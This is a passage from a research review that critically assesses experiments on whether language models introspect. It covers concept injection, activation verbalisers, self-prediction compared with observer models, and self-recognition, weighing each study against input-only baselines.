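Steinmetz Yalon and colleagues ran an experiment to rule out the possibility that models were matching patterns in the text. They took a hidden state that encoded the false answer and added it to the model's hidden states as the model processed the question, from the token after the false answer onwards. The text stayed the same, so they reasoned that a model relying on superficial patterns would give the same labels as before, while a model that monitored its internal state would report the change.

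The reports did change. This table shows the share of factual questions for which each model reported low or high dominance:

| Model | Report about | Low: before → after | High: before → after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma | False answer | 54% → 20% | 17% → 47% |
| Gemma | True answer | 48% → 58% | 35% → 23% |
| Llama | False answer | 64% → 40% | 7% → 24% |
| Llama | True answer | 23% → 73% | 36% → 5% |

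All of these shifts are in the direction we would expect from monitoring. The results on the pronoun task were less consistent. Gemma's reports of high dominance for the false answer rose from 17% to 48%, but for the true answer its reports of both low and high dominance increased. Llama answered "low" almost every time, with or without the injection.

Singh and colleagues reply that a model reading the text would respond in the same way. A model has access to the words only through its hidden states. If it infers the label from the names in the question, adding more "New York" to its hidden states changes which names it represents, or how strongly it represents them, and this changes the label.

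This reply is convincing against the inference that Steinmetz Yalon and colleagues drew, because they wrongly assumed that the injection wouldn't affect pattern matching. But unlike the original task, the injection produces a shift that an input-only baseline can't explain, since the text stays the same and so does the baseline's prediction. The reports therefore carried some information that was absent from the prompt. The experiment doesn't show whether that information was about the model's beliefs or about what it seemed to be reading. Separating the two would require injections that change how dominant an answer later becomes without making the model register a different name, or the reverse.

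### Systems that describe activations in words

The same difficulty affects tools that translate hidden states into ordinary language. One language model, called the verbaliser, receives hidden states from another, called the target, and answers questions about them. If this works, researchers could find out what a model knows without relying on its self-reports.

*Do Activation Verbalization Methods Convey Privileged Information?* (Li, Ceballos Arroyo and colleagues, 2025) tested two such methods. Patchscopes, which belief dominance also relies on, inserts a single hidden state into a new prompt, which the verbaliser then continues. Latent Interpretation Tuning (LIT) trains the verbaliser to answer questions about the hidden states of a whole text. Earlier work had evaluated both on simple facts. For example, the target reads a text that mentions the United States, and the verbaliser has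 to name the country's currency. As a baseline, the researchers gave the verbaliser the text instead of the hidden states.

| Average accuracy over six kinds of fact | Llama 3.1 8B | Ministral 8B |
|---|---|---|
| LIT | 0.64 | 0.61 |
| Patchscopes | 0.38 | 0.27 |
| Text only | 0.64 | 0.68 |

LIT beat the text-only baseline on some kinds of fact. With Llama, it was better at naming athletes' sports (0.84 against 0.76) and positions (0.66 against 0.59). Part of this advantage may come from the scoring, which required the answer to appear within the first 20 tokens. LIT teaches the verbaliser to answer briefly, while an untrained model tends to give longer answers.

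The verbaliser in these tests was a copy of the target, so the text-only baseline can recompute every hidden state it was not given by reading the text. This hardly matters for a benchmark about currencies and athletes, since any well-informed reader would know the facts, but a copy would be the wrong control if the benchmark were about facts peculiar to one model.

In a second experiment, Li, Ceballos Arroyo and colleagues trained a separate model to reconstruct the original text from the hidden states at one layer, a technique called text inversion. An ordinary language model then answered the questions from the reconstruction. With hidden states from every token, this method averaged 0.64, the same as LIT. A verbaliser could therefore succeed without learning anything about the target, by treating the hidden states as a slightly garbled copy of the prompt and answering from its own general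 knowledge.

To test whether verbalisers can do better, the researchers invented people with made-up biographies and trained only the target on them, so any correct answer had to come from the target's hidden states or from a guess. In one version, the details fitted the names, which made the country of origin easy to guess. LIT named the right country 72% of the time, against 36% for the text-only baseline. When the researchers shuffled the details among the names, LIT fell to 3% and the baseline to 2%. When they used fantasy names and fantasy details, every method scored zero on every question. They also ran the reverse experiment, training the verbaliser on the fantasy people but not the target. LIT still gave answers that matched the biographies between 12% and 45% of the time, depending on the question. Some of these will have been lucky guesses, since each detail had at most ten possible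 values, but the rest can only have come from the verbaliser.

These results are good evidence that verbalisers fill gaps with their own knowledge, but weaker evidence that they overlook private information, because the hidden states may not have contained much of it. In a follow-up with 200 fantasy people, a probe was trained directly on the target's hidden states. For people it hadn't trained on, it identified the details only 18% to 38% of the time. A model can store a fact in its weights without representing it in the hidden states that the researcher passes on.

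### Attempts to rule out text inversion

Newer verbalisers, known as activation oracles, come with some precautions. *Activation Oracles* (2025) describes a training task in which the oracle gets the hidden states for a stretch of text and must produce the words just before or just after it. These words never overlap with the stretch, which is meant to force the oracle to use the hidden states for more than copying. That works against the crudest form of inversion. But the preceding words are still part of the prompt, and any competent language model can guess at the following ones, so an oracle could master this task using only information about the text.

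The evaluation suite in *Building Better Activation Oracles* (2026) includes a test called "Not Just Reading Tokens", which gives the oracle hidden states for the same tokens in two different contexts and checks whether its answers differ. An oracle that only recovered those tokens would give the same answer both times. Passing therefore shows that the oracle uses information beyond those tokens, but that information may come from earlier in the prompt, so the test does not rule out that an input-only baseline given the full prompt could do as well.

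A cleaner design keeps the answer out of the text altogether. Torrielli and Schneider-Kamp (2026), in *Confidence and Calibration of Activation Oracles for Reliable Interpretation*, used models with a secret word trained into them that never appears in what they write. The oracle has to find the word from the hidden states, so reconstructing the prompt doesn't help. Their study was about how far to trust an oracle's answers. For free-text answers, they found that the best guide was how often the oracle gave the same answer across 20 attempts.

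### Models trained to explain themselves

If models have privileged access to their own workings, it should be easier to train them to explain themselves than to explain other models. Li, Guo and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Training Language Models to Explain Their Own Computations* by training several models to explain the same target model. They counted a trained copy of the target as the target explaining itself, although training changes the copy but not the target.

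In the first task, the explainer receives a direction from the hidden states of the target, Llama 3.1 8B, and describes what kind of text activates it. For a direction that responds to Tokyo, Paris and NYC, a good description would be "city names". All training and some tests used directions from a sparse autoencoder, a tool that breaks hidden states into many separate features. Another test used whole hidden states.

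| Explainer | Similarity to the target's hidden states | Score on features | Score on whole hidden states |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B (the target) | – | 76.2 | 49.7 |
| Llama 3 8B | 97% | 77.0 | 49.3 |
| Llama 3.1 8B Instruct | 85% | 77.1 | 46.9 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 21% | 74.1 | 33.8 |
| Qwen3 8B | 0.1% | 70.3 | 21.1 |

(The feature scores are a language model's ratings of the descriptions. The scores for whole hidden states measure how well a description predicts where in a text the direction is active. Both have a maximum of 100.)

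An input-only baseline has nothing to read here, because the explainer gets a vector and no text from the target's prompt. The table raises a different doubt, because the target explained itself no better than its predecessor, Llama 3 8B, explained it. The scores were higher when the explainer's hidden states more closely resembled the target's, especially in the last column. The 70-billion-parameter model needed an extra layer to translate the target's vectors into its own format. It scored only 12.6 on whole hidden states when that layer started out random, and 33.8 when the researchers first trained the layer to line up the two formats.

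Li, Guo and colleagues report this pattern and still describe the advantage as privileged access. Singh and colleagues object that it follows from how the models are built, because a model works in its own internal format and every other model has to translate. The advantage has practical value, since the target model reached most of its final performance with under 1% of the training data. But a closely related model shares the advantage, so it isn't knowledge that only the target model has about itself.

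Another of their tasks puts all the relevant information in the text, so the input-only comparison applies. The target, now Qwen3 8B, answers a multiple-choice exam question with a hint such as "Hint: A" added at the end. The explainer has to predict whether the target's answer would change without the hint and, if so, to what. Llama 3.1 8B, trained to make the same predictions about Qwen, receives only the question and the hint, so it serves as an input-only baseline, and a much stronger one than a classifier that counts words.

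| Explainer of Qwen3 8B | Prediction exactly right |
|---|---|
| Qwen3 8B, trained | 83.4% |
| Llama 3.1 8B, trained | 58.1% |
| Qwen3 8B, untrained | 8.9% |

Before training, Qwen almost never predicted that its answer would change, so any self-knowledge it had did not show in its predictions. After training, it beat the outside model by 25 points. None of the other results about hidden states or beliefs has held up as well against an input-only comparison. This is likely because a copy of Qwen can simulate Qwen by answering the question without the hint. It is less clear how much of the gap depends on information only Qwen has. An outside model that could answer more of the exam questions correctly might close part of the gap, because the correct answer is also a good guess at what Qwen would choose.

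## Other models as outside observers

Suppose a model has to predict the second letter of the word it would use to complete the phrase "Near the summits of Mount". If it would write "Fuji", the correct reply is "u". A classifier that counts words is unlikely to get this right, because it has no information about the names of mountains. Beating it would only show that the model can complete sentences, which is already known.

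An observer model is a second language model that predicts the first model's behaviour from the same text. It is a much stronger baseline because it has general knowledge, and researchers can also train it on thousands of the first model's answers so that it learns patterns in that model's behaviour. It still lacks the first model's weights, the numbers that determine how a model responds. If the first model predicts its own behaviour better than a capable observer does, general knowledge and a record of past behaviour can't easily explain the difference.

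### Training two models to predict one

Binder, Chua and colleagues (2024), in *Looking Inward*, ran the best-known test of this kind. They used hypothetical questions, which give a model a prompt and ask about some property of the answer it would produce, such as its second letter, whether it would be an even number, or whether it would favour the more wealth-seeking option. They didn't ask for the whole answer because a model could then ignore the hypothetical and simply respond to the prompt. The model had to reply immediately, without writing out any reasoning. The test worked like this:

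1. Collect a model's answers to prompts from six datasets, such as unfinished Wikipedia sentences and sequences of countries.
2. Train the model on about 30,000 hypothetical questions about those answers.
3. Record the trained model's answers, since the training changes its behaviour slightly, and train an observer on the same number of questions about them.
4. Test both models on six other datasets, such as sequences of animals.

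| Model to predict | Itself, before training | Itself, after training | Observer, after training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 70B | 26.4% | 48.5% | 31.8% (GPT-4o) |
| GPT-4o | 32.6% | 49.4% | 36.6% (Llama 3.1 70B) |

Each model predicted itself better than the other model predicted it, so the advantage can't come from one of them being more capable overall. GPT-3.5, an older model, had an advantage of only 0.8 points.

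More training data probably wouldn't have closed the gap, because GPT-4o's accuracy at predicting Llama stopped improving after about 10,000 examples. In that check, however, GPT-4o reached 35.1% with the full 30,000 examples, compared with 31.8% in the main result, so Llama's advantage may be closer to 13 points than 17. In the version published in 2025, Binder and colleagues also tested whether the wording had confused the observer, since its training questions used "you" to refer to another model. Changing "you" to "another model" raised GPT-4o's accuracy at predicting GPT-4 only from 34.9% to 35.7%, while GPT-4 predicted itself with 48.6% accuracy.

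They then changed a model's behaviour to see whether its self-predictions would follow. They trained the GPT-4o that had learned to predict itself on 1,000 ordinary answers written by Claude 3.5 Sonnet, none of them to hypothetical questions. On prompts where its answers had changed, its predictions matched the new answers 35.4% of the time and the old ones 21.7%. This is hard to explain if the model had memorised facts about itself during the earlier training. But this comparison doesn't include an observer that had seen the same 1,000 examples, which might have guessed some of the changes. Such an observer would have had more trouble with an arbitrary change, such as the randomly assigned preferences that other experiments train into models.

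The self-prediction advantage did not extend to every task. Models could not predict the sentiment of a film review they would write, the name of a story's main character or the length of a response any better than by guessing the most common answer. Most also failed to predict whether their answer to a question would be correct, which P(IK) is meant to measure. When predicting whether Llama would change its answer after being asked "Are you sure?", Llama was 74.5% accurate and GPT-4o was 76.5% accurate, compared with 50% for guessing.

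### Running the answer internally

Binder and colleagues suggest that a model predicts itself by self-simulation, in which its earlier layers compute its completion of the sentence ("Fuji") and its later layers extract the property in question ("u"). An observer model can follow the same steps, but it would use its own completion, which might be "Everest".

Self-simulation fits the pattern of successes and failures. A single pass through a model's layers produces one token, so a model could simulate the start of its answer far more easily than the rest. After training, GPT-4o correctly predicted the first word of its answer 61.6% of the time, the second word 15.1% and the third 8.6%. Self-simulation would also explain the failures on stories and reviews, where the property being predicted depends on a long stretch of text.

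How well the models predict their own uncertainty is further evidence. If a model names "cat" 60% of the time, "bear" 30% and "bat" 10%, it should give "a" a 70% chance of being its second letter. The training data contained only each model's most likely answer, without its probability or the runner-up answers. Yet on one such task, the average gap between Llama's predicted and actual probabilities fell from 23.0 percentage points to 8.7 after self-prediction training, compared with 21.3 after cross-prediction training. Llama improved less on other properties.

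Anyone who can run a model can find out how it would answer a short question by giving it the prompt, as Binder and colleagues acknowledge, so self-simulation isn't needed. The model's access to its own behavior is privileged only compared with an observer who can't run it.

### Correcting for similarity between models

A model may predict itself well simply because no other model is as similar to it. Song, Mahowald and Hu (2025) tested this in *Language Models Fail to Introspect About Their Knowledge of Language* by comparing 21 open models with 1.5 billion to 405 billion parameters. Some differed only in the random numbers used to start their training.

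Their first experiment used pairs of sentences that differ slightly, one grammatical and one not. They measured each model's preference in two ways:

- The *direct* preference is log P(sentence 1) − log P(sentence 2), where P is the probability the model assigns to the sentence as a piece of text.
- The *stated* preference comes from asking the model which sentence is better English, or whether each one is acceptable. When the question offers a choice, it is log P("1") − log P("2"), averaged over both orders of the sentences.

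The direct preference is the ground truth. If model A has privileged access to its own probabilities, its stated preferences should match its direct preferences better than they match those of a near-twin, B. Song and colleagues calculated the correlation for every pair of models, including each model paired with itself. They then used a regression to check whether self-pairs were more strongly correlated than their similarity would predict. They measured similarity by how closely two models' direct preferences agreed.

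On the 294 sentence pairs on which the models did not all agree, a model's stated preferences matched its own probabilities no better than they matched those of its near-twins or other members of its family. The correlation was significantly lower only for unrelated models, by 0.03. After the correction for similarity between models, a model's stated preferences matched its own probabilities slightly less well than expected. In a second experiment, models judged which of two words better continued a text. The result was the same, even with nonsense sentences and random strings of words, where the models couldn't agree merely by all being right.

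The models chose the grammatical sentence well above chance, so they understood the questions. But their stated and direct preferences were only weakly related, with correlations of at most 0.25, so any self-advantage would have been small and hard to detect. The correction also assumes that the effect of similarity is linear up to the point where models are identical. Comparisons between nearly identical models depend less on this assumption, but all of those models came from one family, OLMo 2.

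### Why the two results are compatible

Binder and colleagues trained their models to predict themselves, while Song and colleagues tested models without this training. Before training, Binder's models did about as well as always guessing the most common answer, with only GPT-4o doing slightly better. In both studies, then, models without special training showed little self-knowledge on these tasks. Training may have taught Binder's models to use information they already had but didn't normally report.

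The two studies also used different observers. Binder and colleagues did not use near-twins, so even if the self-prediction advantage is real, a sufficiently similar model might share it. The closest they came was having GPT-4o predict GPT-4, another OpenAI model. GPT-4o's accuracy levelled off at 36.2%, hardly better than its 35.1% on Llama, but OpenAI has published too little about the two models to say how similar they are. A decisive test would be to train a near-twin to predict the target and compare its accuracy with the target's accuracy at predicting itself.

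*Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* (2026), Lindsey's paper on concept injection, reconciles the results in a similar way. It concludes that models predict themselves better than they predict other models because each has access to its own learned abstractions, but that this doesn't show awareness of their own processing. This seems right, and it fits the finding that Llama 3 8B could explain the features of its successor, Llama 3.1 8B, as well as the successor could.

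More recent comparisons with observers have had mixed results. *Would this change your answer?* trained Qwen3-8B and Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on claims about their own behaviour and about each other's, and in both cases the observer did as well as the model itself. Many of the claims concerned real users' conversations, where answers are probably too long for a model to simulate. *Evaluating and Improving LLM Self-Modeling* (2026) also found no consistent advantage for self-prediction, and the predictor's general ability mattered at least as much as whether it was predicting itself. But Qwen beat its observer by 25 points in the hint experiment by Li and colleagues, where the answer was a single letter.

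Observers can also do better than the model when both have the same record. In *Strangers to Themselves* (2026), models predicted how often they would show various behaviours in evaluations. When they saw their own measured history, their predictions correlated with the truth at 0.19 on average, while Claude Sonnet 4 reached 0.28 from the same histories. Claude may just have been better at reading such records, but that can't explain why the models were no better at predicting themselves from their own history than at predicting another model from that model's history.

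The best recent evidence for a self-advantage comes from *A Positive Case for Faithfulness* (2026). It compared models' explanations of their own behaviour with other models' explanations of the same behaviour, measuring how much each helped a third model predict what the explained model would do. Self-explanations helped more in every model family, even when the outside explainer was the stronger model. Some models could draw on reasoning they had written before answering, but the advantage also appeared in Gemma 3, which doesn't write any. However, the outside explainers all came from other families, so self-explanations could have helped more because the explainer was more similar to the model being explained.

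### Guessing the sampling temperature

Comșa and Shanahan counted Gemini's guess at its own sampling temperature as a modest example of introspection, although Gemini based it on text that anyone could read. Song, Lederman and colleagues (2025), in *Privileged Self-Access Matters for Introspection in AI*, compare this to someone who wakes up, looks at a thermometer and reports having a fever. They would count a report as introspection only if it is more reliable than any method an outsider could use with the same amount of computation.

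They repeated the experiment with two GPT models and two newer Gemini models. Each model wrote a sentence about elephants, unicorns or murlocs (creatures from a video game) and then judged whether its temperature was high or low. Some prompts asked for a "factual" sentence, some for a "crazy" one, and some for just a sentence. The temperature ranged from 0 to 2 in steps of 0.1.

The models almost always answered "high" after a crazy sentence and "low" after a factual one, whatever the real temperature. Three of the four also answered "high" more often for the imaginary creatures than for elephants. They were judging how creative the sentence was, which the prompt had largely determined.

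In a second experiment, other models read each prompt and sentence and guessed the writer's temperature. The writers were no more accurate than these observers. A writer could have had an advantage, because a high temperature makes a model choose words it considers unlikely, and only the writer has its exact probabilities. The writers either didn't use this information or didn't benefit from it.

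This tie between writers and observers is weaker evidence about privileged access than it seems, because neither beat chance. *In-Context Neurofeedback* (2026) therefore overstates the result when it describes the observer as able to infer the temperature. A stronger objection to the original example is that such reports are inaccurate once the prompt varies, so they fail Comșa and Shanahan's own condition that a report be accurate. They had warned that the judgments were sometimes wrong, and had deliberately chosen an older Gemini model whose writing varied more with temperature. That model was no longer available by the time of the second study.

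### Recognising one's own writing

Simple cues can reveal who wrote a text, so a model that picks out its own writing may not know anything about itself. In one early experiment described in *Style, Not Self* (2026), GPT-4 recognised its own summaries with 73.5% accuracy without special training. In another, Llama 3 8B largely lost the ability to tell its own text from other models' when the researchers made the texts the same length. A model can also score well by guessing. *Know Thyself?* (2025) asked ten models whether they had written each of 1,000 texts. Each model had written 100 of them, so a model that always answered "no" would score 90%.

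*From Simulation to Enaction* (2026) found that chat models are more certain about the next word when reading their own text than when reading another model's, even when both models wrote as a pirate. This certainty may be a less obvious signal of authorship, and an outsider can't calculate it without running the model. But researchers measured it rather than relying on the models' reports, and the text itself may still reveal the author.

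A text classifier can test how much the words alone reveal. *LLM Self-Recognition* (2026) instead uses perplexity as the baseline for a classifier trained on the model's hidden states. Perplexity measures how unlikely a text is under the model. Since it also comes from the model, beating it doesn't show that the hidden states contain anything an outside observer couldn't find in the text.

*Represented but misread* (Laubrock, 2026) included proper text baselines, though mostly for the easier question of whether a human or an AI wrote a text. The German texts were 300 chat messages cut to 25 words, 103 newspaper segments and 238 textbook summaries. Six open models with 4 to 12 billion parameters judged them, both before and after being trained as assistants. Laubrock also trained probes on the models' hidden states and compared these with four baselines. Two counted words or short strings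 of letters, one used 14 surface statistics such as sentence length and punctuation, and one used the average layer-0 embedding.

Laubrock measured performance with *d′*, which is zero at chance. The table converts *d′* to AUROC by taking the share of a standard normal curve that lies below *d′*/√2.

| Predictor | Chat messages | Newspaper segments | Textbook summaries |
|---|---|---|---|
| Word counts | 0.89 | at least 0.99 | at least 0.99 |
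| Probe on hidden states (median) | 0.83 | 0.97 | above 0.99 |
| Models' answers before assistant training (median) | 0.44 | 0.51 | 0.56 |
| Models' answers after assistant training (median) | 0.31 | 0.44 | 0.49 |

The layer-0 baseline scored 0.85 on the chat messages, so the network's processing added little or no information beyond the words themselves. The comparison is fair because the probes and the baselines learned from the same labelled texts. Without the baselines, the probes' scores could have been mistaken for evidence that models have an inner sense of whether a machine wrote a text.

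The models' answers were much worse than the probes', and on the chat messages they tended to rank human texts as more AI-like than AI texts. Most of the assistant models treated long words and nouns as signs of AI, but in these chats the AI messages used more verbs. Showing a model 16 labelled examples improved its answers on the chats in 8 of 11 cases. The classifiers learned from many more labelled texts, which partly explains the gap between them and the models' unaided answers.

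None of the six models had written any of the chat messages, so their judgments don't show whether models can recognise their own work. A pilot study tested this with GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6, which had written the AI messages. Across the different wordings of the question, GPT-5.4 labelled at most 7% of its own messages as AI, and Claude at most 14%. Their confidence ratings were more informative, with AUROCs of 0.53 to 0.73 for GPT-5.4 and 0.69 to 0.90 for Claude. The models were evidently biased against answering "AI", even when they could partly tell which messages were more likely to be machine-written. Claude's best score is about the same as the word-count classifier's 0.89, although Claude had no labelled examples to learn from.

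## Tests in which the prompt carries no information about the answer

When a model beats an input-only baseline, the baseline may have been weak. Researchers can avoid this by choosing the right answer at random, without regard to the prompt. If the answer is independent of the prompt, no classifier that reads only the prompt can be expected to beat chance, however large it is and however much data it is trained on. In practice, researchers do this by changing something inside the model without changing the prompt.

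### Reporting random preferences

Plunkett, Reddy and colleagues (2025), in *Self-Interpretability*, trained GPT-4o and the smaller GPT-4o-mini to make choices on behalf of 100 characters. Macbeth always chose between condos, for example, and Thor between refrigerators. The experiment worked like this:

1. For each character, draw five random weights between −100 and +100, one for each attribute of the options, such as a condo's floor area or ceiling height.
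2. Use the weights to work out which of two options the character prefers. Train the model on 50 such choices per character, without showing it the weights.
3. Have the model make 50 new choices per character, and estimate the weights it actually uses.
4. In separate conversations, ask the model how heavily it weighs each attribute, and compare its reports with the estimates.

Macbeth is as likely to want low ceilings as high ones, so common sense doesn't help the model guess his preference. The model also can't look back at its choices, because it never makes a choice and reports a weight in the same conversation.

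| Correlation with the weights the trained model uses | GPT-4o | GPT-4o-mini |
|---|---|---|
| Reports by the original model, before any training | .10 | −.01 |
| Reports by the model trained on choices | .54 | .50 |
| Reports after further training in reporting | .74 | .75 |

The original models serve as an input-only baseline because they get the same prompts but lack the new preferences. GPT-4o's correlation of .10 may reflect ordinary preferences that remained after the training and are predictable from common sense.

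For the last row, Plunkett and colleagues trained the models to give the correct weights for half of the characters and tested them on the other half. The weights were random, so one character's can't be inferred from another's, and this training can't have supplied the answers. The training also improved the models' reports about preferences they already had. Those preferences weren't randomly assigned and probably resemble most people's, so that result needs an ordinary input-only baseline.

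The trained models' knowledge may not be about themselves. A person who had read fifty of Macbeth's choices between condos could describe his taste, and a second model trained on the same choices might report the weights behind them as well as the first. According to Singh and colleagues, Plunkett and colleagues also accept that the reports may come from stored self-knowledge rather than from monitoring a decision as it happens.

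### Injecting a concept

In *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models*, Lindsey tested whether models notice vectors added to their hidden states. To make the vector for the concept "all caps", he recorded a model's hidden states on a prompt in capital letters and subtracted its hidden states on a control prompt. He then told the model that he could inject thoughts into it and asked whether it noticed one. On injection trials, he added the vector to the model's hidden states from just before the question until the end of the reply.

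Claude Opus 4 and 4.1, the most successful models, noticed and correctly named the concept about 20% of the time at the best layer and strength. None of the standard Claude models reported an injection in 100 control trials, which is compatible with a true false-positive rate of up to about 3%. If half the trials contain an injection, a model with these rates is right 60% of the time. An input-only baseline would be right 50% of the time because it receives the same text on every trial.

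Injection could also make a model more likely to answer "yes" to any question. Lederman and Mahowald (2026) tested this in *Emergent Introspection in AI is Content-Agnostic*, using 821 concepts and two large open models, Qwen3-235B and Llama 3.1 405B. Excluding garbled and off-topic replies, Qwen reported an injection in 4% to 54% of injected trials, depending on the layer, and Llama in 4% to 32%. Neither model reported an injection in the control trials, but there were only 30 of these for Qwen and 50 for Llama.

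Under injection, Qwen still answered "no" to most simple questions whose answer was obviously no, but it did worse on questions that resembled the real one. At the layer with the 54% detection rate, under the strongest injection, it claimed 29% of the time that it felt as though it had hands and agreed 16% of the time that Donald Trump was injecting thoughts into a cow. At many other layers, it was as likely to say that another model had received an injection as that it had received one itself. Lederman and Mahowald base their case for introspection on the layers where Qwen reported an injection in itself clearly more often than it made these errors. That is reasonable, but part of the 54% probably reflects a readiness to agree with strange claims.

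### Repeating a fixed sentence

*In-Context Neurofeedback* tests whether a model can change its hidden states as well as report them. Ji-An and colleagues' version of neurofeedback let the model choose what to write, but here it must write the same sentence on every turn. After each turn, a probe converts the model's hidden states into a score, which the model's task is to raise. An observer who sees the sentence and the scores can't tell which property of the hidden states the probe measures.

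The models showed no reliable control. Some effects were statistically significant, but they were small and inconsistent across models and datasets. This failure is weaker evidence about self-knowledge than a success would have been, because a model might register its own state accurately and still be unable to change it while writing prescribed words.

### Is it an injection or just something odd?

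If a model reports injections accurately, it must be using information that isn't in the prompt, but that information may not be about injections. In Lindsey's experiment, "someone altered my hidden states" and "something is unusual" are true on exactly the same trials, so a model that could detect only the second would look as if it had detected the first.

Singh and colleagues tried to separate these by adding a third kind of trial, in which the prompt, rather than a change to the hidden states, pushes the model toward the concept. Before the description of the experiment, they inserted a message telling the model that it was obsessed with the concept and that everything it wanted to say was related to that concept.

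When the only options were "injection" and "no injection", Llama 3.1 70B and Qwen3-32B detected real injections, with very few false alarms on ordinary trials. But they also labelled many of the obsession prompts as injections. When the researchers added a third option, that someone had manipulated the text, Llama's accuracy was close to chance, and it chose "injection" too often. Qwen mostly answered that nothing had happened. Gemma 3 27B, which had roughly reproduced Lindsey's result with two options, also failed with three.

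Singh and colleagues conclude that the models' success with two options may reflect sensitivity to anything irregular. They don't conclude that the models lack introspection, and they expect that training could teach models to tell the two interventions apart.

The two-option result is weak support for this reading, because a prompt that plants an obsession is arguably closer to an injected thought than to nothing. The three-option test is fairer, but the message about the obsession is in the prompt, so an input-only baseline could identify all the trials that contain it. If it guessed between the other two options on the rest, it would score about 67% on an even mix of the three kinds of trial, while chance is 33%. Llama therefore failed to use information in the prompt, which suggests that it didn't understand the question or the options. Qwen's preference for "nothing happened" also isn't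 what we would expect from an anomaly detector.

Other experiments suggest that an oddity in the text isn't always enough to trigger a report. Lederman and Mahowald replaced the model's "Ok" with an unexplained word, such as "Bread", and neither of their models reported an injection when nothing was injected. Lindsey also injected a concept while a Claude model was reading an unrelated sentence. Claude models could repeat the sentence and name the injected concept, both well above chance, so they didn't simply mistake the injection for part of the text.

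Another of Lindsey's experiments is harder to interpret. He inserted an out-of-place word, such as "bread", into the model's response and asked whether it had meant to say it. The model usually called the word an accident. If he had also injected "bread" into its hidden states for the text before that word, it tended to accept the word as intended, though the text was the same. Lindsey infers that the model checks its earlier hidden states to see whether it had planned the word. But the injection may also have made the earlier conversation seem to be about bread, in which case the word would no longer look out of place.

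### Noticing an injection without naming it

Lederman and Mahowald argue that models detect that something is unusual but not what it is. On this view, a model names the right concept only because the injection makes it more likely to talk about that concept.

The main evidence comes from the models' wrong guesses. Of 4,733 wrong concepts that Qwen named, 75% were "apple", which was also Llama's most common wrong guess, at 21%. If the models had partial information about the injected concept, their wrong guesses should have been related to it. Instead, both models guessed words that were more concrete, pleasant and common than the injected ones.

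This shows that the models often had no idea what the concept was, but it doesn't rule out that they sometimes recognised it. If a model recognised the concept on some trials and said "apple" on all the others, its wrong guesses would still be unrelated to the injections, because they would all come from trials on which it didn't recognise the concept.

Replacing "Ok" with "Bread" gave the models a hint, because on injection trials "Bread" was the name of the injected concept. In Qwen, the hint raised detection by at most 11 percentage points at any layer, and correct naming by as much as 18. In Llama, the largest gains were 8 points for detection and 9 for naming. An input-only baseline could also name the concept from the hint, so the gain in naming isn't evidence of introspection. But the gain does suggest that the models detect an injection in one way and guess its content in another,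 from whatever clues they have. Qwen also named the concept far less often when the researchers stopped injecting before its reply began.

### Asking where the injection is

A bias towards answering "yes" doesn't help a model when the question is where the injection happened. In *Detecting the Disturbance* (2025), a model reads ten sentences and has to identify the one that contains an injected thought. The experimenters put the injection in each position in turn and keep the sentences the same, so an input-only baseline is right one time in ten. The paper reports accuracy of up to 88%. *Introspection Fine-Tuning (IFT)* (2026), which trains small models for such tasks, adds a comparison of strength. The experimenters inject the same concept into two sentences at different strengths, such as 7 and 3, and ask which injection is stronger.

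These tests control well for yes-bias and for cues in the text. They are less convincing as evidence that a model monitors its own thinking, because the 88% accuracy came from injections into the early layers, and accuracy fell to chance beyond layer 8. An injection into the first layers is much like a change to the text, since it gives the network a token whose vector matches no real word. Detecting the injection may therefore be more like noticing an error in the input than monitoring thought.

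*A mechanistic study of language model introspection* (2026) includes a partial check. The models in the study had to find an injection among ten tokens. When the experimenters replaced a token with the concept word and injected nothing, the models rarely picked that token, so they weren't just looking for the concept. But an injected vector may be stranger than any real word, so the misprint explanation remains possible.

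An injection also leaves traces at later tokens in any network, because later tokens draw on earlier ones. This is a problem for studies that use probes to locate injections, so *A Closer Look at Language Model Introspection* (2026) includes untrained networks with random weights among its controls. If a probe can locate an injection in one of those, the probe's success in a trained model needn't reflect anything the model learned.

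### Which concept was it?

In *Latent Introspection*, Pearson-Vogel, Vanek and colleagues (2026) injected concepts into Qwen2.5-Coder-32B during the first exchange of a conversation, then stopped injecting them before asking about them. They had fixed the text of that exchange in advance, so the model's earlier replies couldn't reveal the injection. When they asked the question, the only traces of the injection were in stored calculations from the first exchange.

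With the question alone, the probability that the model would answer "yes" was 0.2% without an injection and 0.3% with one. When the prompt also included a document explaining how a model might have access to its earlier states, with a summary of Lindsey's findings, the probabilities were 0.8% and 39.9%. The document was the same on every trial, so it can't have revealed which trials contained an injection.

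The researchers also gave the model a list of nine concepts and asked which one they had injected. They scored the answers by mutual information, which measures how much the answer reduces uncertainty about the concept:

*I*(concept; answer) = *H*(concept) − *H*(concept | answer)

Here *H* is entropy, a measure of uncertainty in bits. Nine equally likely concepts have an entropy of log₂ 9, or about 3.17 bits, so perfect answers would score 3.17 and random ones 0. The model scored 0.61 bits without the document and 1.05 with it, which is roughly like narrowing nine candidates to six without the document and to between four and five with it.

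The best of 24 prompts reached 1.66 bits. With that prompt, the answers identified "programming" almost every time and "death" 89% of the time, but never "cats" or "bread". The researchers read those answers from layer 62 of 64 because the signal fades in the final layers. The figure therefore reflects information inside the model more than what the model would say.

These results count against the view that models detect only that something is wrong. Random noise of the same size as the injected vector hardly changed the model's answers, so not every disturbance changes them. Lederman and Mahowald reply that the experiment doesn't separate recognising a concept from being more likely to mention it. After an exchange whose hidden states have been shifted towards the concept of death, a model might pick "death" from a list because the conversation seems to be about death.

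The effect of the wording supports this reply. Asking vaguely whether some concept seemed particularly salient was the most reliable way to get accurate answers, and a model could answer that question without any notion of injection. Accuracy with that question was between 68% and 84%, where chance is 50%. A prompt that wrongly said the researchers had retrained the model worked about as well as the correct description. The control questions raise another doubt. Injection did not affect answers to obvious factual questions, but it raised the probability of "yes" by up to 26 points on questions that people often get wrong, such as whether snakes have eyelids. The largest rise on questions about injection was 39 points, but with several prompts, answers to the confusing factual questions shifted more than answers about injection.

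The explanatory document had opposite effects on the two larger models. It raised Qwen2.5-72B's accuracy to 89% but lowered Llama 3.3 70B's from 75% to 38%, well below chance. In the main model, prompts that improved detection also tended to improve naming (a correlation of .68). In the two larger models the correlation was weak and not significant, which fits Lederman and Mahowald's view that detection and naming are separate. Pearson-Vogel and colleagues say they are claiming only that models can report interventions, not that models monitor their own thinking.

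### Second-order computation

Singh and colleagues require second-order computation in addition to privileged access. The report must come from a representation about the model's other representations. They compare this to reflection in programming. An ordinary program uses the values in its memory, while a reflective program can also obtain descriptions of those values and act on them.

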